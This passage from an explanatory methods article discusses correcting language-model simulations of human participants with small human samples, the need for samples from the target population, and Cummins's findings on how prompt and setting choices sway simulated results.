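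corrected effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in the small sample

Suppose a large simulation predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 9 points. The researcher then runs the experiment on a few hundred people and simulates those same people:

| | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| Simulations of the same people | 66 | 75 | +9 |
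| People minus simulations | +4 | −2 | −6 |

The model overstates the effect by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 9 − 6 = 3. Although the simulation triples the effect, its answers are only one point too low on average across both conditions. Comparing only average answers would therefore have revealed almost no error.

In this example the correction gives the same answer as the human experiment alone, but the simulation can make the estimate more precise. If the simulated sample is large enough, the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the gap between human and simulated answers varies from person to person. With 100 people per condition and a standard deviation of 25 points in their answers, the human experiment alone has a standard error of 3.5. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.8, the same as a human experiment with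 about 156 people per condition.

That saving is worthwhile, but an effect of 3 points would still be hard to distinguish from zero. If the model predicts individuals so badly that the gaps vary more than the human answers do, this simple correction makes the estimate less precise. Realism therefore matters here because it can reduce the number of participants needed, but it isn't evidence that the simulated effect is right.

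### Why the human sample must come from the target population

A correction removes the model's error only for the population that the human sample represents. Suppose a message has an effect of 6 points in the United States and 3 in Kenya, and a model predicts 9 in both. The model overstates the effect by 3 points for Americans and by 6 for Kenyans. A researcher who corrected the Kenyan simulation with data from American participants would get 9 − 3 = 6, which is the American effect and twice the Kenyan one.

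In general, correcting a Kenyan simulation with American participants gives

corrected effect = human effect in the United States + (simulated effect in Kenya − simulated effect in the United States)

The estimate is right only if the model correctly predicts how the effect differs between the two countries. This difference, called cultural moderation, is what the researcher wanted to find out, and it is what models have least often been shown to predict.

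A sample from the right country can also be unrepresentative. Students in Nairobi may respond differently from herders in northern Kenya, so their answers cannot safely correct a simulation of the herders. A survey without an experiment, even one that covers the whole country, can correct the simulation's average answers but not its estimates of an intervention's effect.

Correction with human data is least helpful for the groups researchers most want to simulate. Scholars have proposed using models to study hard-to-reach groups, but correcting a model's results for such a group requires running the experiment with some of its members.

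When there are no human results for an intervention, Li and Ji suggest calibrating against similar experiments or running a small pilot. If neither is possible, researchers can check whether the simulated answers change sensibly when the content changes, although this cannot show that the estimated effects are accurate. Li and Ji recommend using uncorrected estimates only to generate hypotheses or to choose which interventions to test on people.

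### Choosing among prompts until one fits

Researchers who simulate participants have to choose a model, a temperature, the details in each persona and how to ask the questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much these choices can change the results. In the first of two studies, Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on racial preferences and the other on whether people get what they deserve. The correlation between the two was 0.26 in people's actual answers, but the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across 252 combinations of reasonable choices.

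Small changes in settings could change the correlation substantially. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. The correlation fell to −0.18 when the temperature was raised to 1.5, and to 0.00 when it was lowered to 0.5.

Cummins also reanalysed a well-known simulation of American voters, in which the relationships between answers had matched the human pattern fairly well (a correlation of 0.72). Among 66 alternative combinations, those that produced enough usable answers had correlations between 0.23 and 0.84. A researcher who tried only one combination could have concluded that the method worked very well or hardly at all.

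A researcher who already has a human result can easily find a combination that seems to match it. Suppose 20 prompts give simulated effects of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19 points. One of them will be within half a point of any effect a human pilot finds in that range. If the pilot's standard error is 4 points, the closest prompt may match the pilot's sampling error rather than the true effect.

Cummins tested this by splitting the 85 people into two halves and choosing the combination that best matched the first half. Its error was 0.003 in the first half and 0.381 in the second. Part of this increase came from the small human sample, since the human correlation also differed between the halves (0.17 and 0.36). The same procedure worked much better with the 500 voters, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A large enough human sample can therefore help researchers choose a combination,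 at least for the same population and the same kind of result.

Combinations that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on others. In the first study, those that ranked people more accurately on the questionnaire about deserved outcomes tended to estimate the correlation between the two questionnaires less accurately. Cummins recommends deciding in advance which result the simulation should match, and reporting how conclusions change across all reasonable combinations.

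With prediction-powered inference, a badly chosen prompt makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the researcher chooses the prompt before seeing the human data used for the correction. Otherwise, the prompt may fit those particular people unusually well, making the correction too small. Researchers comparing countries would therefore need two human samples from each, one to choose the prompt and another to correct the effect.
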